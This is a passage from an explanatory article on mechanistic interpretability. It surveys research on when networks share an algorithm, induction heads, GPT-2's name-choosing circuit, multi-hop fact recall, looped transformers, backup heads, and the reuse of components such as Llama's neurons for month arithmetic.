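Which row to use depends on the purpose. The second might suit someone who wants to know whether training reliably produces similar solutions. Predicting which sums will go wrong when a circle is damaged requires the third and fourth, because the errors depend on both how the network combines the points and the order of the numbers on each circle.

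Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats an algorithm as a set of programs that are essentially the same. The strictest rule for sameness makes every program its own algorithm, while the loosest groups all programs with the same results, which would make quicksort and mergesort one algorithm because both sort lists. Most people would want a rule in between, but the paper calls the choice subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) go further in *When are two algorithms the same?*, arguing that no suitable rule for grouping programs into algorithms exists.

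Sun and Toneva prove a version of this point for neural networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. If two networks counted as the same whenever some description fit both, then any two networks with the same outputs would count as the same, because "turns this input into that output" always fits both. Asking whether a single network could implement both procedures doesn't help either, because one network could run the clock and pizza algorithms side by side and average their scores. Any useful comparison therefore has to fix a level of detail first.

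### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva also propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm when nobody knows what the algorithm is. Their principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so the test uses a sample:

1. Take two networks that do the same task, and make a variant of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
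2. Record the internal states of the networks and their variants on the same inputs, and measure how well a linear map can turn the states of one into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat with new variants, and count how often the answer is yes.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

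$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of repetitions and $s$ is the number of times the answer was yes, counting both networks. Suppose that in 100 repetitions one network is closer to its own variant 60 times and the other 70 times. Then $s/n$ is 1.3 and congruity is 0.7. If both are always closer to their own variants, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and they wrote six procedures for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count appears twice. They turned each procedure into a transformer and trained 100 more networks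 to match it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 trained networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between networks built from the same procedure and lower between networks built from different ones. Different sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the procedures that look for duplicates. This graded result is useful because two algorithms can share some of their steps. However, the labels are not entirely independent of the theory. Sun and Toneva trained the 100 networks to respond to interchange interventions as the original did, and passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a network uses the intended algorithm.

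Sun and Toneva also tested language models on completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, the same kind of task that Sutter, Minder and colleagues used with Pythia. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on another sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the families. Some pairs were exceptions. For example, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and the medium-sized GPT-2 matched better than expected.

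If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. In this test, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was equivalent to the one with 160 million. But models in the same family have similar designs and training data, which could make their internal states similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The experiment with lists is less open to this objection, because networks of very different shapes matched when they had the same procedure.

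According to the theory behind the test, two networks must use different algorithms if their internal states are far apart after allowing for differences in their outputs and for information lost in the comparison. Similar states are good evidence of a shared algorithm only if the algorithm is specific enough to restrict how networks can implement it, because very different networks can implement a vague one.

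Modular addition also shows why the choice of variants matters. Two clock networks with no frequency in common would probably get a low score, because no linear map can turn waves of one frequency into waves of another. The test would then count them as different, although both follow the same four steps. It would count them as the same only if the variants included other frequencies. Sun and Toneva accept that the level of detail in the comparison depends entirely on the changes used to make the variants. Researchers using the test therefore don't have to name the algorithm, but they still have to decide which differences matter.

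## Why one procedure is spread across layers

The addition networks in the previous section needed very few layers. Language models have dozens, and a procedure that takes three steps to describe may run through most of them. Researchers call such a procedure "distributed", but they use that word for four different arrangements:

| Spread over | Example |
|---|---|
| Successive layers | One layer works out an intermediate result and a later layer uses it |
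| Neurons in one layer | In the best-studied addition network, hundreds of neurons in one MLP block shared the work |
| Token positions | In the "Nobel Peace" example, a head carries information from the first word to the second |
| Redundant copies | Several heads can do the same job, so removing one changes little |

A network can have one of these arrangements without the others. For example, the addition network had only one layer. A computation can also be split across several attention heads in the same layer, as a later section describes. These differences matter in experiments because someone who patches one layer at one token position may find only one step of a procedure.

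### Copying what came next

The simplest well-understood procedure that needs two layers is a copying rule. Given text of the form "A B ... A", the network predicts B, because B followed A last time. If a story mentions "Mary Smith" and later "Mary", the network predicts "Smith". *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits Elhage and colleagues with the term "induction head" for this mechanism, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied it in language models.

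Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLP blocks, and then read the procedure from its weights. On the text A B C D A, it works like this:

| Position | Token | State after the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | B, preceded by A |
| 3 | C | C, preceded by B |
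| 4 | D | D, preceded by C |
| 5 | A | A, preceded by D |

The first head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous token into the current position. It writes the copy in different directions from the token already there, so position 2 can hold both "B" and "preceded by A". At position 5, the second head attends to position 2 because it is marked "preceded by A", and copies B from it. The output weights turn this into a prediction of B.

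A single attention head in the first layer cannot do this. A head scores each position by comparing the state there with the state at the position it writes to, and in the first layer those states contain only a token and its position in the text. The right answer is B for the text A B C D A and D for the text C B A D A. But both texts have B at position 2, D at position 4 and A at the end, so at the last position the head gives B the same score in both texts, and likewise D. It therefore scores B above D in both texts or in neither, and must fail on at least one.

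One layer can get around this with more heads and an MLP block, but only if the network is very large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that one layer has to be exponentially larger for this task than is enough for two layers. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, a one-layer network has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

However, a longer description doesn't always need more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even when the network has to match the last several tokens rather than just the last one.

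Larger models depend on this mechanism too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on learning patterns in artificial token sequences. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

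### A circuit with gaps between its steps

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so none of them can use the output of another head in that layer. A head that needs another head's output must therefore be in a later layer. Independent steps can share a layer, as the two comparisons do in the equality network.

A language model's circuit for choosing a name shows both this ordering and some spread that the ordering doesn't explain. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and on sentences of this kind the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure is enough: list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0 to 11, with 12 heads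 each. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work:

| Role | Layers | Position | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0, 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token heads | 2, 4 | "went" | Mark this word as preceded by "John" |
| Induction heads | 5, 6 | Second "John" | Find that mark and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 7, 8 | Last word | Turn later heads' attention away from "John" |
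| Name movers | 9, 10 | Last word | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10, 11 | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9, 10, 11 | Last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here "John". In this circuit, the induction heads find the word after the first "John", as they would in the copying task, but later heads use that word's location instead of the prediction "went".

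The main steps happen in order because each depends on an earlier one. The name movers need the inhibition signal to avoid "John", and the inhibition heads need the information that "John" appears twice. But this dependence doesn't explain why a signal that is ready in layer 0 goes unused until layer 7. Wang and colleagues replaced only the part of one head's effect on another that doesn't pass through any other head, and found that duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 affect the inhibition heads in this way. The residual stream allows such wide spacing but doesn't require it.

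Wang and colleagues also worked out what the inhibition heads pass on. One signal carries the name to avoid, and the other carries the position to avoid. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and measured the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's scores. It was roughly

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is right, unrelated or reversed. With both signals right, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured lead was 3.55. With the right name but the wrong position it gives −1.32, and the measured lead was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore communicate mainly by pointing to a place in the sentence.

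If the model finds the answer by dropping repeated names, it should make more mistakes when "Mary" is repeated too. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%.

The circuit is incomplete. On its own it reproduces 87% of the full model's lead, but when Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads to remove, they found some that affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They also left the MLP blocks largely unexplained, although removing all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

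Training does little to make any of this more compact. It adjusts all layers at once to improve the output, which depends on sums in the residual stream. If a step has to add 1 to some direction, one layer can add 1 or two layers can add 0.5 each, with the same error in the output. Weight decay may even favour the split. If each contribution is proportional to a single weight, the penalty on squared weights is $1^2 = 1$ for one layer and $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for two. This argument shows only that, in simple cases, splitting a step increases neither the error nor the penalty. The three name movers, which do the same job in two different layers, are consistent with this explanation, but researchers would have to change the training to test it properly.

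### Facts that a network must learn twice

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) points out that each layer in a standard transformer has its own weights. A network that needs the same operation at two depths must therefore learn it twice. Questions that combine two facts are a good test of this.

Suppose a model has learned that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben was born in Lima. To say where Ana's teacher was born without writing out intermediate steps, it has to retrieve "Ben" and then use that to retrieve "Lima". If early layers do the first retrieval, later layers have to do the second. But when someone asks directly where Ben was born, the early layers can retrieve "Lima" and the later layers only have to pass it on. Training on the direct question may therefore never store the link from Ben to Lima in the later layers.

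*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an eight-layer transformer and 40,000 facts about made-up entities. The model trained on every fact individually and on questions that combined two facts, but 5% of the facts never appeared in those questions. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a modified network, described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | With shared layers |
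|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in combinations | Practised in combinations | Learns to answer | 100% |
| Held back | Practised in combinations | Learns to answer, but later | 97% |
| Practised in combinations | Held back | Stays near chance | 97% |
| Held back | Held back | Stays near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network had learned all the facts, so missing facts cannot explain its failures, which occurred only when the second fact was one it had never used as a second step. The first step worked, since the model had usually found the bridge by layer 5, and a bridge state taken from a different fact about the same entity worked equally well. For single facts, a linear map could predict the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers were only passing on an answer already present.

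Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the held-back facts, which were presented as internal states instead of words. The training included no new two-step questions. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose substantially, which is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked a usable copy of those facts.

In another experiment, the four upper layers used the same weights as the four lower ones, which produced the last column of the table. This raised the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's states at layers 1 and 5 from about 0 to 0.81, so the second half of the network could process the bridge entity like a word in the question. On questions in ordinary language, the modified network did less well on held-back second facts, scoring 79% when the first fact was practised and 66% when it was not.

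Pretrained models have a related timing problem. In the model that *Back Attention* (2025) examines, layers 20 to 31 store the facts that link an entity and a relation to an answer. When the model gets a two-step question wrong, information about the bridge entity tends to arrive at layer 28, so the model can combine it only with the facts stored in the last four layers.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that trained models look up one bridge after another in successive layers, and proves that a model using this method needs more layers as the chain grows. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that entities don't always become readable from a model's internal states in that order. It tested GPT-J and Llama 3 on questions they answered correctly. For questions with three facts, the final answer was readable at the last word of Llama 3's prompt from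 about layer 5 on average, while the two bridges became readable only at about layers 18 and 15. The early answer might come from a direct association between the question and the answer, and a readable state isn't necessarily one that the model uses. Still, given these results, we can't assume that every correct answer came from looking up the facts in order.

Models seem to learn very slowly, under ordinary training, to look up two facts in sequence without writing down the first. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on a question that asks for a birth year but requires them to identify the person first. Most models scored close to random guessing. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, began to do better, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Models can avoid this difficulty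 by writing down the intermediate answer. It then enters the first layer as a new token, so the early layers can look up the next fact.

### Using the same weights again

Sharing weights between the two halves of a network is a simple case of a looped transformer. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines the general case by the rule

$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r)$$

where $h_r$ is the state after $r$ rounds and $F_\theta$ is a block of layers whose weights $\theta$ stay the same in every round. A block of two layers that runs four times has the depth of eight layers but the weights of two. Some designs relax this by adding a small correction for each round.

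In theory, looping suits chains of lookups well. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a looped transformer with a single layer can follow a chain of references with far fewer weights than an ordinary network. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) applies the explanation for the two-step experiment here too: after the network finds each bridge, it can use the same retrieval operation again. But looping doesn't let a model store more facts per parameter. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites experiments with the looped model Ouro in which looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter, though looping preserved or improved the ability to combine stored facts. *Loop the Loopies!* also warns that badly designed loops can drift away from a correct answer or fail to use their extra depth.

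*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that a round generally does not correspond to one step of the algorithm, because each round updates every token position at once. Suppose the prompt lists where each of many arrows leads, and the task is to follow eight arrows. In one round, every position could look up where its own target leads, so that each position has its destination two arrows ahead. A second round would extend this to four arrows, and a third to eight.

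In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained one network to follow eight arrows in eight rounds and another to do it in six, and decoded a prediction after every round. The first network advanced about one arrow per round on some inputs and about two on others. Once it reached the target, it stayed there.

After the second network had finished, they froze its weights, applied a learned linear map to the state at each position, and ran one more round. One map made the network advance one arrow with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 48.2% without a map. Another made it advance two arrows with 98.2% accuracy. Neither map could move information between positions, so the shared layers must have done the lookup.

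The attention proportions accounted for part of this effect. Copying them from runs with the one-arrow map into runs without it raised accuracy, averaged over three networks, from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying them in the other direction lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. The same weights can therefore carry out different steps, depending on the state that enters them. Sharing weights means the network doesn't have to learn an operation twice, but a researcher still has to look at the activations to find out which operation each round performs.

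### Backup heads and counterweights

Backup heads in the name circuit can hide much of the effect of an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads made up most of the loss. Four of these closely resembled name movers, while the rest behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally.

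Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so should favour networks that can cope with damage. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the compensation across the heads of a Pythia model with a billion parameters and found that it occurs for many heads in later layers, but is imperfect.

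Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by measuring how much damage removing a head does in the intact model and how much it does once the name movers are gone. Removing a backup does much more damage in the second case. Given a randomly chosen known backup and a randomly chosen other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups compensate for the name movers in particular.

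"Backup" suggests a part that waits until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the compensation comes from parts that are working all the time. Two toy networks show the difference. In both, a head contributes $p = 1$ to the right answer:

| | Head intact, $p = 1$ | Half strength, $p = 0.5$ | Removed, $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: $\text{ReLU}(1 - 2p)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
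| Counterweight: $-0.3p$ | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |

With the switch, the total is 1 both before and after the head is removed, because a second part takes over completely. With the counterweight, the total falls from 0.7 to 0. The head contributed 1, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.7 because the counterweight also stops subtracting 0.3. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that something had repaired the other 0.3.

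Removing the head completely cannot distinguish between these explanations, but weakening it gradually can. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. They first identified one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict, and then changed the neurons' signal in stages, from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. A later part's contribution fitted the line

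$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the opposite one. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the part is a counterweight. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from 0, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the part's range. The researchers had selected parts linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for the model as a whole.

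In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that the negative name movers opposed the right answer less after the name movers were removed, and that one of them began to support it. The backups had also made small positive contributions in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' theory includes backups that do nothing until needed, but the documented ones seem to be active already and to contribute more as other heads are removed.

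### Seventy-five circuits for one task

If a model has several ways to produce the same behaviour, different searches may find different circuits. Makou and colleagues tested how meaningful these differences are. In their task, a longer version of the induction example, a model sees five tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens and the first five tokens again, and then has to produce the target. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency ranges and a mixed control condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

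The search method tests connections one at a time and removes each one if the output barely changes without it. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different conditions shared on average only 37% of the connections that appeared in either one. Two circuits for the same condition shared only 39%, and a circuit from one search worked about equally well on the data from another. The low overlap between conditions is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common tokens differently.

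Makou and colleagues then looked at which connections the circuits shared. Those found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. This shared core includes most of the heads that carry out the two steps of induction. Connections found in only one condition could do nothing alone, but adding them to the connections common to all five conditions helped with every kind of token. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points for the frequency range in which the search had found the added connections and by 73 points for the others.

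Interchange interventions gave results consistent with this. When the researchers replaced the state at the last position with one from a different frequency range, each of the four larger models gave the answer belonging to the new state at least 94% of the time. Swaps between frequency ranges worked about as well as swaps within a single range.

A method that never finds different mechanisms would give the same results, so Makou and colleagues also built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt, or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules.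 Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a difference between mechanisms, at least one this large in a small network.

The choice of test also affects how well a circuit appears to work. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, including connections that the search excluded. Makou and colleagues compared this loose test with a strict one that keeps only the selected connections. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions gave 12% accuracy under the strict test and 85 points more under the loose one. The loose test lets information travel through the excluded connections, so an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect.

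In a smaller experiment on choosing "is" or "are", connections specific to one frequency range also helped almost as much on others. These findings don't prove that the models contain many complete copies of the procedure. Some variation comes from noise in the search, and some occurs because several small subsets of the same network are sufficient. Makou and colleagues consider separate pathways in the model plausible but say their evidence doesn't establish them. They also didn't test whether circuits use the same connection at different token positions.

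A procedure may be more spread out in larger models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites earlier work showing that, on the task of choosing the right name, larger Pythia models need more components than smaller ones even when they follow the same procedure.

### Steps that stay in one place

A procedure can run through many layers while one of its steps takes up only a very small part of the network. In the two-layer network that Muşat and colleagues analysed, each attention step takes up exactly one head, though with only one head per layer, there were few other places for the steps to go. But in a simplified version, they showed that the whole mechanism could develop by training only three numbers, one for each layer's attention and one for the output. This worked as well as training all the weights.

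In the true-or-false experiment, replacing the activation of one neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its value for the opposite verdict reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53%. Almost half of the preference therefore came from elsewhere. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, a similar effect took two neurons, which were in different layers in each model. Even a step that depends heavily on so few neurons can therefore be spread across layers. These neurons also carry only the verdict. To judge a statement about a city or a person, the model first has to recall the relevant fact, and the experiment doesn't show where that happens.

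## Reuse of one computation in many contexts

In Llama, the same neurons represent whether a statement is true for statements about cities and statements about people. The extent of such reuse matters a great deal for interpretability. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model used a separate mechanism for every task, the collection of task circuits would be no easier to understand than the whole model.

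### Three kinds of reuse

Researchers use the word "reuse" for three different things, which need different evidence:

| Kind | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights: the same weights run at every token position | An MLP block processes "August" in the same way wherever it appears | The design of the network guarantees it |
| Shared components: the same head or neuron serves several tasks | One neuron helps to add both hours and months | Removing the component harms both tasks, and it has the same effect in both |
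| Shared operation: different components carry out the same step | Two layers can each look up where someone was born | A state from one works in place of a state from the other, and a state from a different operation does not |

An attention head shows what the guarantee of shared weights covers. When the head is at position $d$, its score for reading from position $s$ is

$$\text{score} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s$$

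where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the states at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix of weights. Many models also rotate the states by an amount that depends on their positions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, prove that one can count this rotation as part of the states, which leaves a single matrix $\Omega$ for each head at all positions. A network that has learned to match names at the start of a text therefore doesn't have to learn it again for the end.

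The guarantee holds only within a layer, since the next layer has its own weights. It also doesn't mean that the weights do the same job everywhere. The looped network in the previous section used the same weights to follow either one arrow or two, depending on its starting state.

### Adding months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), shows that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. Placing the months on a circle of 12 points and turning by six, much as small networks do when they learn modular addition, would also be plausible, since language models store months and weekdays in circles, but the model does not use this method.

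The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and gave it plain sums of numbers up to 100. When the question covered no more than one full cycle, the model was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most mistakes came from questions that ran past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December.

Distributed alignment search located where the model combines its two inputs. For all three cyclic tasks, swapping either the starting point or the number of steps worked with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token. Just after that block, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swapping the answer now worked almost perfectly. Separate searches for each task, including plain addition, found the same block.

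Four separate procedures could still happen to be in the same block, so Feucht and colleagues moved states between tasks. They took the state from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, where it should produce "February" if the two tasks share a code for sums. At layer 18, the transfer worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly, and it worked at least 40% of the time for every cyclic task.

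The opposite swap is more revealing because it distinguishes ordinary addition from rotation around a 12-point circle. If the model adds 8 and 6 to work out "six months after August", placing its state from that question in an unrelated sum should make it answer 14. A model that used the circle could not pass on 14, because 14 and 2 are the same point on it. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. (Sums in questions about months never reach 100, so the model may not store a hundreds digit for them.) The swaps also gave different numbers for sums that correspond to the same month. Four months after May and nine months after December are both September, but their sums are 9 and 21.

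This experiment also explains some of the model's errors. On month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June.

### Periods of 2, 5 and 10

Llama stores the sum on several circles at once, as the small addition networks do. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360n/T$ degrees, so numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ share a point. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums and could reliably recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, which is why they call the method base-10 addition. The sums in their month questions run from 2 to 36, and 14 looks like this:

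| Period | Angle of 14 | Other sums at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | Every even number |
| 5 | 288° | 4, 9, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 144° | 4, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 252° | 34 |
| 12 (for comparison) | 60° | 2, 26 |

The last row shows the circle one would expect for months, since 2, 14 and 26 all correspond to February. Of the periods the model uses, only period 2 puts those three numbers at the same point, and it also puts all other even numbers there.

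Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, and the shorter periods help separate them, just as extra frequencies do in the small networks. Switching off just two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even made the model give more probability to the neighbours of the right answer.

To check that the model uses these circles, the researchers changed the angles directly. In "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. Changing it to 6 means moving the angle from 252 to 216 degrees on the circle with period 10, from 144 to 72 degrees on the one with period 5, and from 180 to 0 degrees on the one with period 2. The model should then answer "June" instead of "July". Such changes shifted the answers towards the target in all the tasks, although the probes had been trained only on plain sums. But the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as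 strong as the original, so the later layers may also use other information.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP block in layer 18 has thousands of neurons, but few write much into the directions that hold the answer. Feucht and colleagues counted a neuron if more than 0.4 of the length of its output vector lay in those directions. This gave 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Except for one hours neuron, all the neurons counted for hours, months and weekdays were also counted for addition. The tasks therefore share neurons, though not every task uses all 28 strongly.

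Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the block to zero cut it only to 86%. Most of that loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the set of 28 probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

Each neuron belongs to a group with one period and writes onto the circle with that period. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, and follows the same pattern for June, the sixth month. The neurons in Llama compute two weighted sums of their input and multiply them, which suits this task because adding angles requires products of coordinates. In one neuron with period 5, the first sum responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by five. Six hours after 15:00 satisfies both conditions, and the total, 21, also leaves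 remainder 1. In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between the two sums in this way. The neurons find the answer together, with the outputs in each group adding up to a vector that points at the correct angle.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses the same components for the same operation in several tasks. The neurons overlap, removing them harms performance, and states from one task have the predicted effect in another. The supposed carry variable that other researchers fitted to the same model passed swap tests but failed a removal test. The account is incomplete because Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so a question about four months before July might involve different neurons.

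### Repairing one task with heads from another

An earlier and better-known case involves attention heads. Merullo and colleagues found the circuit that GPT-2 medium uses to choose a name in the "Mary and John" task, then looked for the circuit it uses in a task with different content. In the second task, the model reads that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and has to give the colour of the pencil.

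Both tasks start with heads that detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and end with mover heads that copy an answer from the text. Between these steps, the name task uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads to collect information about the subject of the question and steer the mover heads towards the right colour. Of the 32 heads that were important in at least one task, 25 (78%) were important in both. The other seven were three content gatherers, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

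In the colour task, GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours on the table, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, the way they attend to the wrong name in the other task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

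The size of the improvement is weaker evidence than the downstream effects, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. When they corrected the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, even though the model normally uses it poorly for colours.

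Chance cannot explain the 78% overlap, because two random sets of this size among the model's 384 heads would share only about two heads. But the overlap may arise because some components matter for nearly everything a model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this possibility on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five newer models. With circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

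In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. Li and Subramani conclude that earlier studies of overlap, including the one on names and colours, could not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This criticism is fair when applied to the percentage of overlap. It has less force against the repair, which tested what particular heads do, and the circuits for names and colours contained no MLP blocks.

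### Heads that find the next item

Some attention heads have a function that can be described without mentioning any task. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The same heads work on numbers, months and days.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, repeated the finding in an 18-layer model. The researchers took the model's early state for each item and multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head copies. For the best head, the list item with the highest resulting score was the correct next item about 80% of the time. Because this test uses the head's weights directly, it shows what the head would write if it attended to the item, but not whether it does so in real text. The researchers therefore also ran the model on whole sequences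 and replaced each head's output with its average. The three heads that scored highest in the first test ranked first, third and fifth by how much this hurt the model's performance.

For the input "1", the best head scored "2" highest, but its next-highest scores included "two", "second" and "February". These errors suggest that the head combines two simpler operations, one that moves to the next position in any list and one that stays within the same list. When the researchers looked for patterns common to all the model's heads, they found separate patterns that roughly match these operations. A head that splits the task this way can handle many lists without storing a rule for every pair of neighbouring items.

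### Vectors for steps of reasoning

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, look for reusable steps on a larger scale, in the text that a model writes while it works on a problem. They call a minimal step, such as finding the nearest city on a route, an "algorithmic primitive". Their main model was Phi-4, and their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The method has four steps:

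1. Record the model's internal state at each token it writes, and sort the states into 50 clusters.
2. Read the tokens in each cluster, with the text around them, and name the step they seem to belong to.
3. Average the outputs of 35 selected attention heads over the tokens in the cluster. The result is the "primitive vector".
4. Add the vector to the model's state while it works on a problem, and see whether the step becomes more common.

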